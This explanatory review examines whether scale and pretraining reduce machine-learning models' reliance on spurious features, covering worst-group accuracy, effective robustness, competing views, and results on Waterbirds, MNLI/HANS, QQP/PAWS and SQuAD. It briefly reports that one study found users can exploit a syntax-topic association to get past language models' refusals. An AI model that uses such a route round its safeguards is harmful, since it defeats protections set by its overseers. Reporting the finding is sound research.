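# Whether scale and pretraining reduce reliance on spurious features

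## Spurious features, pretraining and how reliance is measured

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the right answer in a machine-learning model's training data but not reliably elsewhere. The usual example is grass in photographs of cows. People mostly photograph cows in pastures, so a model trained on these photographs can score well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. The core feature is the property that makes the answer right, here the animal's body, and it keeps predicting the answer when the surroundings change. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

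*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess whether a patient had pneumonia from how common the disease was at that hospital. Developers have since trained far larger models on far more data. Researchers disagree about how much this growth has reduced reliance on such cues, and about why some shortcuts remain.

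The cow example began with a handful of pictures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added camels in deserts and turned the example into a thought experiment about a network that nobody trained. Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test, using images from wildlife cameras at fixed locations in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of images wrong at locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the background was not the whole cause.

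Ordinary testing tends to miss reliance on spurious features because developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so a cue that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, in which the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have passed the ordinary test. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Networks tend to favour the less complex pattern even when all the available features predict equally well. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call this tendency simplicity bias in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

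### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of them. The background is the spurious feature, and in the other 50 photographs, the counterexamples, it points to the wrong label. The table compares a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the animal's shape and is 92% accurate whether or not the background matches.

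| Group | Photographs | Background rule: correct | Shape rule: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The background rule, which relies on the shortcut, has an average accuracy three points higher than the shape rule's. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples, with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. By this measure, the background rule scores 0% and the shape rule 92%.

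Trained networks usually fall between these extremes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, which suggests that it used both the bird and the background. Stopping training early lowered average accuracy only slightly, to 93.8%, but lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7%.

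Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious feature in advance and labelling it, and a group can score badly for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the training method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came second to last on another image benchmark, NICO++. To see why, they trained the same network twice, once normally and once with extra weight on the small groups, and measured, on a log scale, how much better the reweighted version explained the worst group's labels. The result was 1.32 on Waterbirds and −0.47 on NICO++, so discouraging the shortcut did not help on NICO++, and the low scores there probably reflect hard pictures. Worst-group accuracies are therefore safest to compare between models on the same test.

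### A cue can be spurious for one task and useful for another

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that in this dataset the water in the background is spurious when the task is to name the bird, but is the core feature when the task is to name the habitat, for which the bird is an unreliable hint. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives an example from language. In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" are associated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is spurious for judging sentiment. If the task is instead to identify what is being reviewed, "pizza" is the word that gives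 the answer.

Some cues are harder to classify as spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, consider negation words in the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data "not" is correlated with contradiction, and a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" is taking a shortcut. Yet no reader could do the task while ignoring the word. They distinguish the probability of necessity, which is the chance that replacing the word would change the label, from the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that inserting the word into an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A film director's name scores low on both for the sentiment of a review, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. So a model may be right to use "not", as long as it also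 uses the rest of the input.

Statisticians use a different test and call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Moonlight does not cause tides, but it predicts them fairly well because both depend on the phase of the moon. Bell and Wang (2024) use this example in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers judged spuriousness by causation. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation generalises to new data. Every correlation fails on some new data, so a developer still has to decide which conditions the model should withstand.

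### Pretraining, fine-tuning and scale

Pretraining is the first, general training of a model on a large body of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. A model trained from scratch skips pretraining and learns only from the task's data. Post-training is the later stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or reasoner, using examples, preferences or rewards. In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

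Scale can mean the number of parameters (the weights and similar numbers) or the amount of pretraining data. The largest image model that *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examined had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion pairs of images and text. Developers tend to increase both together, so comparing a small released model with a large one is not enough by itself to determine which caused a difference. Pretraining alone also does not guarantee low reliance on spurious features. The Waterbirds network that scored 60.0% on its worst group had started from pretrained weights. A residual shortcut is a shortcut that remains after large-scale pretraining.

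### Effective robustness

Most large image collections have no labels for spurious features, so researchers compare a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set with its accuracy on a shifted one, collected elsewhere or under other conditions. A model that scores higher on the shifted set may simply be a better classifier overall, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) showed in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They took 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on both its ordinary test set and ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of test set. All 78 did worse on ImageNetV2, and their ordinary accuracy predicted their shifted accuracy almost perfectly.

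Effective robustness takes that general improvement out. In Taori and colleagues' notation it is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of model f, acc₂ its shifted accuracy, and β(x) the shifted accuracy to expect from a baseline model with ordinary accuracy x. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) sets out the recipe for β. One takes a pool of reference models trained on ImageNet, converts every accuracy x to its logit, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and fits a straight line from the ordinary logits to the shifted ones. Reading a new model's expected accuracy off the line, and converting it back from a logit, gives the baseline to subtract.

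As a hypothetical example, suppose that for models trained from scratch, the odds of a right answer are a third as high on the shifted data as on the ordinary data, which gives a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on logit scales. A small model with 75% ordinary accuracy (odds of 3 to 1) then gets 50% on the shifted data, and a larger one with 90% (9 to 1) gets 75%. The larger model's shifted accuracy is 25 points higher, and its gap between the two tests is 15 points instead of 25, but both models lie on the line, so both have an effective robustness of zero. A pretrained model that scored 90% on the ordinary data and 80% on the shifted data would have an effective robustness of 5 points.

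A network can have positive effective robustness and still lose accuracy on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand small deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test made from video frames, but were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than the same networks without that training. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) argues that when models are trained on different datasets, using a single ordinary test set as the baseline can make some of them look more robust than they are. It proposes controlling for accuracy on several test sets.

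There is also the question of what has shifted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, and the test reverses the pattern; every kind of picture in the test already occurred in training. In the other, the training photographs come from daytime and the test photographs from night. A model can gain effective robustness in the second case by coping better with darkness, whatever shortcuts it still has. So effective robustness is direct evidence about shortcuts only when the shift breaks the link between the cue and the label. (Tests of language models also use paired scoring and selectivity, which compare the answers to altered versions of the same question.)

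### Where shortcuts come from

**The fine-tuning data.** This source is the easiest to demonstrate because a researcher can plant the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the experimenters filtered restaurant reviews to keep only positive ones that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not. A model trained on the remaining 4,038 reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. Unlike the cows and camels data, this training set contained no counterexamples to penalise the shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Fine-tuning on the biased reviews reduced the model's accuracy on test reviews in which the correlation was reversed. The experimenters had tagged the reviews with their concepts to make the pattern easier to learn, so the result shows that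 a pretrained model can learn such a rule but gives little evidence of how readily it would do so without the tags.

A model can pick up a shortcut from its prompt. Suppose a user gives it six reviews labelled by sentiment as examples, and every positive one happens to mention ambiance. The model may apply that pattern to a seventh review. Its weights haven't changed, and the shortcut goes away when the user deletes the examples or adds a few that break the pattern.

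A model can also have a spurious association before the user supplies any examples. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested Llama-70B on judging patients' drug use from clinical notes, without demonstrations or task-specific training. The model wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that recorded drinking, against 29% of those that recorded none. For smoking, the figures were 61% and 30%. The paper describes pretraining as the likely source of the errors. The test rules out the prompt's examples and fine-tuning on the task, but it cannot separate pretraining from post-training. Adding three demonstrations to the prompt significantly reduced the errors, so a prompt can weaken a shortcut as well as create one. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-8B, on clinical notes brought its error rate down to 36% for smokers and 7% for non-smokers. Both rates are far lower than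 Llama-70B's, but the gap between them is 29 points, close to Llama-70B's 31.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) offers an account of how pretraining could produce such errors. The way people select text for a collection creates correlations between otherwise independent features of a prompt, and these carry over into the model's estimate of the answer. More data may not fix this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that arise from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from those that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water. A larger and more varied collection should dilute the first kind but will still contain the second.

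With commercial models, it is often impossible to tell which source is responsible. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with subject areas, and pointed to FlanV2, a public collection of examples for teaching models to follow instructions, as the cause. For two of the models it tested, GPT-4o and Llama-4, this explanation is speculative because the researchers could not confirm that the models were trained on FlanV2.

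## Three views of what scale does to shortcuts

Researchers hold three views of how scale affects shortcuts. The removal view is that larger models with more varied pretraining data stop relying on shortcuts. The mixed view is that pretraining corrects one kind of failure, leaves another unchanged and introduces some new shortcuts. The surface-pattern view is that large language models still answer from surface patterns, and may learn subtler ones as they grow. Few researchers hold any of these views in pure form, and the same result sometimes serves as evidence for more than one.

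### Scale and diverse data remove shortcuts

The removal view holds that larger datasets remove shortcuts because they are more varied. In a small collection of farm photographs, grass may accompany every cow. A collection from the whole web also has cows in barns, on beaches and in cartoons, and a rule based on grass gets those pictures wrong. Training penalises these errors, so the model learns to rely on the animal's body instead. This also works for correlations that nobody has identified or labelled.

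*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) makes this case for CLIP, a method that trains image models on pictures paired with text from the web. CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than earlier image classifiers. The researchers examined five possible causes, including the size of the training set and the use of language, and concluded that "the more diverse training distribution is the main cause for the robustness gains". Adding more photographs of the same kind should not raise effective robustness, because earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the same collection lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. The text helps only indirectly, by making it practical to train on a wider range of pictures, since developers don't have to label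 each one by class.

The number of parameters matters because the core feature is often harder to compute than the cue. A cow's body appears at many angles and sizes, while grass is a patch of green texture, and a small network may be able to detect only the texture. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) report that "larger pre-trained models are often less susceptible to spurious correlation", and they advise practitioners to use such models when they have no labels for the groups on which a model might fail. This advice addresses an earlier worry that extra parameters make a model worse on rare groups. They also report that size neither harmed nor helped models trained from scratch, and that when group labels do exist, a training method that minimises the worst group's error generally does better than choosing a larger model.

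Pretraining may also help models learn from rare counterexamples in a task's own training data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models resist spurious features because they "can generalize from a minority of training examples that counter the spurious pattern". For example, a model that can already tell a cow from a horse may need only a handful of pictures of cows on beaches to learn that grass is incidental, while a model without that background may just memorise those pictures. More recent work supports the idea that variety in pretraining builds the necessary background. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), language models pretrained on text with little variety failed to learn the features they needed to generalise, and retraining only their last layer on varied data did not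 fix this.

### Pretraining corrects some failures and adds others

The mixed view rests on an argument by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretraining helps with unfamiliar conditions but not with biased training data. They start by proving this in a simple case.

The case is logistic regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for one label over the other. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, w₀, and fine-tuning then adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the task's data. Each step adds some multiple of the training examples to the weights. It therefore cannot change the part of the weights that is at right angles to all of the training examples. With a suitable step size, the final weights are

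ŵ = w* + P(w₀),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and P(w₀) is the part of the starting weights that training never touches.

Suppose three numbers describe each photograph, one for the animal's shape, one for the indoor or outdoor setting and one for darkness. If every training photograph was taken in daytime, the darkness number is always zero, so training doesn't change its weight from the pretrained value. Pretraining can then determine how well the model works at night. But the training data determine the final weights on shape and setting, whatever their starting values. If the cats are mostly indoors, a pretrained model will rely on the setting exactly as much as a model trained from scratch.

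The proof assumes that the error has a minimum for training to reach, which fails if some rule separates the training examples perfectly. It also treats the features as fixed, but a neural network learns its features, and pretraining may change them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use the theorem as a source of intuition and offer their conclusion as a rule of thumb, which they then tested on image networks. Still, they word it strongly, writing that dataset biases "cannot be overcome by simply leveraging additional pre-training data or larger models". Their practical advice therefore differs from Pham and colleagues'. They recommend combining pretraining with a method for correcting bias, or fine-tuning on a small set of examples in which the cue does not predict the label. The small set need not be varied, because the model gains the ability to handle variety from pretraining.

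*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) supports the other half of the mixed view, that pretraining introduces shortcuts. Its method compares two ways of training a model by identifying which training examples each model's predictions depend on. It then finds groups of test images where the two differ, so researchers do not have to guess the cue in advance. The paper uses this method to compare models trained on the Waterbirds task with and without ImageNet pretraining. It reports that pretraining "reduces dependence on some spurious correlations", such as the one between the colour yellow and landbirds, but also introduces a new one between human faces in the background and landbirds.

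A plausible reason is that a network trained only on a few thousand bird pictures never becomes good at detecting faces, so it cannot use them as a cue, while a pretrained network can. If so, the larger stock of features that the removal view relies on makes the core feature easier to use, but it also makes it easier to use any cue that happens to correlate with the label.

### Large language models still answer from surface patterns

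In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) review the evidence on language models, most with fewer than a billion parameters. They trace shortcuts partly to how people write training examples. When asked to write a sentence that follows from another, people tend to delete words from the original, so word overlap becomes a cue that one sentence follows from the other. Training reinforces any regularity that lowers the error. Models learn the simple ones early, and shortcuts learned early influence what they learn later. Du and colleagues conclude that the models have to some extent "solved the dataset rather than the underlying task".

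They agree with Pham and colleagues that larger models generalise better than smaller ones of the same design, and that small models are more prone to spurious patterns. But they doubt whether statistical training on text can by itself lead to the deeper understanding that hard language tasks need.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, go further and report that larger LLMs "are more likely to utilize shortcuts" when the prompt asks for an answer directly, with or without demonstrations. In one example, a model read that the manager near the professor had recommended the bankers, and inferred that the professor had recommended them, because those words appear in that order. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the largest model in the family they compared beat the smaller ones on most of the tests. In their account, larger models grasp meaning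 better but need a suitable prompt to use that understanding.

The most sweeping version concerns reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that the language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning, and that instead "they attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". A model that does this is not just memorising sentences, since it can match an abstract sequence of steps to a question it has never seen. But the match can be wrong, and the researchers noticed models treating any mention of a discount as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. A solver that does this should not lose accuracy when a question changes but the steps stay the same.

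*BrainBench* (2026) similarly claims that newer language models "default to surface heuristics" when the usual answer is wrong. A standard example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

The example is difficult for the removal view because the rule that people walk to nearby places holds in the world, not just in one dataset, so a larger corpus will still contain it. To remove the shortcut, diverse data would have to include enough exceptions, or a larger model would have to learn enough from a few.

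### Where the predictions differ

The three groups disagree partly because they studied different situations. Fang and colleagues tested image models on pictures from other sources, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on biased data, and Yuan and colleagues mostly questioned finished chat models. A result in one situation does not settle what happens in the others, but the three views still make conflicting predictions.

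One disagreement is about what happens when a task's training data contain few or no counterexamples. On the strongest version of the removal view, pretraining changes which feature a model tends to use, so a large pretrained model should still use the core feature, and larger models should need fewer counterexamples. On the mixed view, the fine-tuning data determine whether a model uses the cue or the core feature, so a model of any size should adopt the cue. The surface-pattern view leads to the same prediction for a different reason, which is that training favours whichever rule is simpler.

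Tu and colleagues fall in between. They credit pretraining with better use of rare counterexamples, but found that their pretrained models did about as badly as models trained from scratch once counterexamples became scarce. They also say that pretraining does not enable extrapolation, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that extrapolation is precisely what it helps with, mostly because the two groups use the word differently. Tu and colleagues mean working out that a cue is unreliable when it never fails in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mean handling inputs that look unlike the training data, and they regard Tu and colleagues' result as consistent with their own account.

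The views also differ on whether diverse data removes shortcuts or replaces them. The removal view implies that reliance falls on all cues, including untested ones. The mixed view implies that some cues weaken while others strengthen, and the surface-pattern view implies that the remaining cues become harder to spot. A benchmark for one known cue cannot distinguish these views, since all three allow reliance on that cue to fall. A researcher has to look for new cues, as Shah and colleagues did, or test on cues that were absent from training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images on cues absent from training. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of some cues helped the models handle cues they had not seen, which favours the removal view. But their overall performance fell, and the paper raises the possibility that the models fundamentally depend on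 shortcuts.

On the removal view, larger models should be less affected by misleading patterns in a prompt's demonstrations or by irrelevant formatting details, because they have more experience of what the task requires. Yuan and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, possibly because larger models are better at picking up any pattern in a prompt, including misleading ones. Their finding rests mainly on comparisons within Meta's Llama families of models, and in the Llama 2 family it is much clearer with demonstrations than without them. The mixed view was not developed for prompts, but extending it to them suggests that biased demonstrations act like biased fine-tuning data, so adding a demonstration that breaks the pattern should help more than adding parameters. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) reports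 a related test in which models answered questions from documents, while features of the documents that should not affect the answer were varied. Models of every family and size were sensitive to some of these changes, although the closed commercial models were highly robust.

It is harder to interpret why a model does worse on a counterfactual variant, which is a familiar task with one rule or fact changed. On the surface-pattern view, the model has memorised patterns, so its wrong answers should tend to be the right answers to the familiar version. On the removal view, the model is weak or the question is harder, and the drop should shrink as models grow. On the mixed view, pretraining should help when the variant merely looks unfamiliar, and much less when it looks familiar but the usual answer is wrong.

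A high score can also mislead. Li and colleagues point out that a model can get questions with a hidden constraint right just by favouring the cautious option. They therefore test selectivity by taking out the constraint and checking whether the answer changes. They found that the constraint "nudges decisions rather than governing them". A model that reasons reliably would change its answer when the constraint is taken out, and if the removal view is right, larger models should do so more consistently.

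Finally, the views attribute the remaining shortcuts to different causes, and so recommend different remedies. If the cause is thin pretraining data or too few parameters, the remedy is more varied data and larger models. If the cause is bias in the task's own data, the remedy is to correct that data, and further pretraining will do little. The link between sentence structure and subject area in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* suggests that post-training is another possible cause. The paper also found that users can exploit this link to get past a model's refusals. It did not test reasoning models, so whether further post-training would remove the link remains open.

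Researchers who hold the surface-pattern view disagree about the remedy. According to *BrainBench*, the models have the relevant facts, such as that a car must be present to be washed, but fail to use them. If so, training or prompting a model to reason for longer should remove many of the errors without more pretraining, as Yuan and colleagues' results with step-by-step prompts also suggest. Mirzadeh and colleagues were more pessimistic. They found that showing a model several worked versions of the same question often did not help, and they doubted that fine-tuning would easily fix the problem. If they are right, longer reasoning should mostly produce longer imitations of familiar solutions, and the errors should persist on questions whose solution differs from anything in the training data.

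## Fine-tuned language models and the rare counterexamples in their training data

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. MNLI, the most widely used training set for the task, has about 393,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction or neutral. When a hypothesis in MNLI uses only words from its premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs labelled entailment and 261 with another label.

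They suspected that models learn a shortcut from this imbalance and answer "entailment" whenever all of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. To test this, they built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses don't follow from their premises. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that relies only on the shortcut answers "entailment" for every pair, so it scores 50%.

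BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, came close to this pattern after fine-tuning on MNLI. It got nearly all the entailment pairs right, but none of the non-entailment pairs in which the subject and object trade places. Yet BERT did well on separate tests of subject–verb agreement, which require a model to tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to MNLI having too little evidence against the shortcut.

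### Changing the source of the text

Around the same time, other tests suggested that pretraining made language models much more robust. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training them on text from one source and testing them on text from another. In rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM, an older kind of network, performed over 35% worse on the new source. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text, did slightly better on the new source than on the old one.

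Larger versions of BERT lost as much accuracy on text from new sources as smaller ones. More varied pretraining text seemed to help, but the amount of text cannot fully explain the differences in robustness, because some of the less robust models used word representations derived from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion.

These results are weak evidence about shortcuts, because text from a new source may preserve the link between the cue and the label. For inference, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI pairs based on telephone conversations, where it scored 81.4%, and tested it on pairs based on letters, where it scored 82.3%. But both sets came from the same crowdsourcing procedure, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that counterexamples are rare throughout MNLI, so a model that relied on word overlap could have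 done well on both. Pretraining also did not improve robustness to every kind of change. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust to noisy data than older models.

### What happens when the cue fails

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where the spurious cue does not predict the label. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base size (about 110 million parameters) and a large size (about 340 million), with a BERT-base that started from random weights. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

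They then repeated the experiment on paraphrases. The training set was QQP, 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, in which pairs with the same words are usually paraphrases. The test set was PAWS, which Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created largely by swapping words within real sentences. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 31% of the PAWS pairs based on Quora questions are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%.

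| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, BERT-base scored 49.9% on HANS, about what the shortcut alone would give. Larger models and more pretraining text both helped. BERT-large beat pretrained BERT-base by 9 points with the same pretraining text, and RoBERTa-base beat it by 12 points at the same model size. On PAWS, no pretrained model scored more than two points above the model trained from scratch.

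Tu and colleagues traced both results to counterexamples. By their count, MNLI has 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy and colleagues found only 261, and Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found 241, probably because they matched words differently. On any of these counts, such pairs make up less than 0.2% of MNLI.

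To test whether the counterexamples mattered, Tu and colleagues deleted non-entailment pairs before fine-tuning, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they deleted more. When they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Deleting the same number of random pairs did not change HANS accuracy. The deleted 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, which suggests that the models also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

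QQP also has 247 counterexamples, so the flat PAWS scores cannot be due to a complete lack of them. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on up to 11,990 pairs from HANS or PAWS to measure how many examples each pattern takes to learn. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with all the pairs. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may therefore be enough to learn the HANS pattern but far too few to learn the PAWS one.

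With enough examples, a pretrained model can learn the PAWS pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85%. A simple model that ignores word order did not learn from the same pairs.

Accuracy on each part of HANS also depends on which counterexamples MNLI contains. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples involve the simplest version of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on that part of HANS but only 63.9% on the part where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".

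Pretraining seems to let a model learn more from each counterexample, probably because a pretrained model already represents who did what to whom. But when there are no counterexamples, the shortcut and the correct rule fit the training data equally well, and pretraining does not reliably lead a model to the correct one. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' argument that pretraining does not correct biased training data, but suggests that pretraining helps more than their argument implies when the data contain a few counterexamples.

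If this explanation is right, giving counterexamples more weight should also help. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, tested this without specifying the cue in advance. They trained on MNLI a simple model that ignores word order, and collected the 63,390 pairs that it either never learned or got right and later got wrong. These pairs included a high share of counterexamples. A second round of fine-tuning on these pairs alone raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, while the same number of random pairs raised it only to 63.6%. The same method raised its PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%. Ordinary accuracy fell by one to two points.

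### Longer fine-tuning, larger models and related tasks

Counterexamples also take longer to learn. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. This is why their BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, while McCoy and colleagues' version, which was fine-tuned for less time, scored 53.8%. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will stop too early, as happened with the Waterbirds network that lost most of its worst-group accuracy.

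Evidence from another task suggests that models learn shortcuts first. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to judge whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. Training error fell faster on examples containing a word that mostly appears with one label than on other examples.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, argue that larger models and longer fine-tuning help more than Tu and colleagues' work suggests. They used the part of HANS that tests the simplest version of the shortcut. After one pass through MNLI, RoBERTa-base got 9.7% of the non-entailment pairs right and RoBERTa-large got 81.4%. After six passes, they got 76.8% and 92.4%. RoBERTa-large's overall accuracy on this part of HANS was 96%. But on PAWS, the best model they tested scored only 56.6%.

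Reliance on the shortcut was measured as a model's accuracy on pairs where the shortcut works minus its accuracy on pairs where it fails. This difference can shrink without much real improvement. For BERT-base, it fell from 93.7 points after one pass through the training data to 18.5 after six. Accuracy dropped from 97.3% to 62.0% where the shortcut works and rose from 3.6% to 43.5% where it fails, so the average rose only from about 50% to 53%. The model had mostly learned to answer "entailment" less often, and was barely better at telling the pairs apart.

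To find out where the larger models' advantage comes from, Bandel and colleagues tested the pretrained models, before any fine-tuning, on 3,000 sentences they had not seen. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the base versions by 15% and 33% on improbable sentences, but by only 4% and 8% on probable ones. Larger models may therefore learn rare patterns better during pretraining. This could help them with rare counterexamples later, but the experiment did not test that directly.

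Training on several related datasets at once (multi-task learning) can also help. When Tu and colleagues added other inference and paraphrase data, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. RoBERTa-base improved on PAWS but not on HANS. The gain on PAWS depended on the counterexamples in QQP. Deleting 228 of them lowered BERT-base's PAWS accuracy from 45.9% to 38.2%. Deleting 727 counterexamples from the added MNLI data lowered it only to 44.3%, about the same as deleting random pairs.

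### Shortcuts in question answering

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, studied seven cues in SQuAD, a popular question-answering training set in which a model must find each answer in a passage. For example, the answer often lies close to words from the question, or in the first two sentences of the passage. For each cue, they split the test questions into two groups by how strongly the cue was present, and measured how far the accuracy gap between the groups exceeded what chance could explain.

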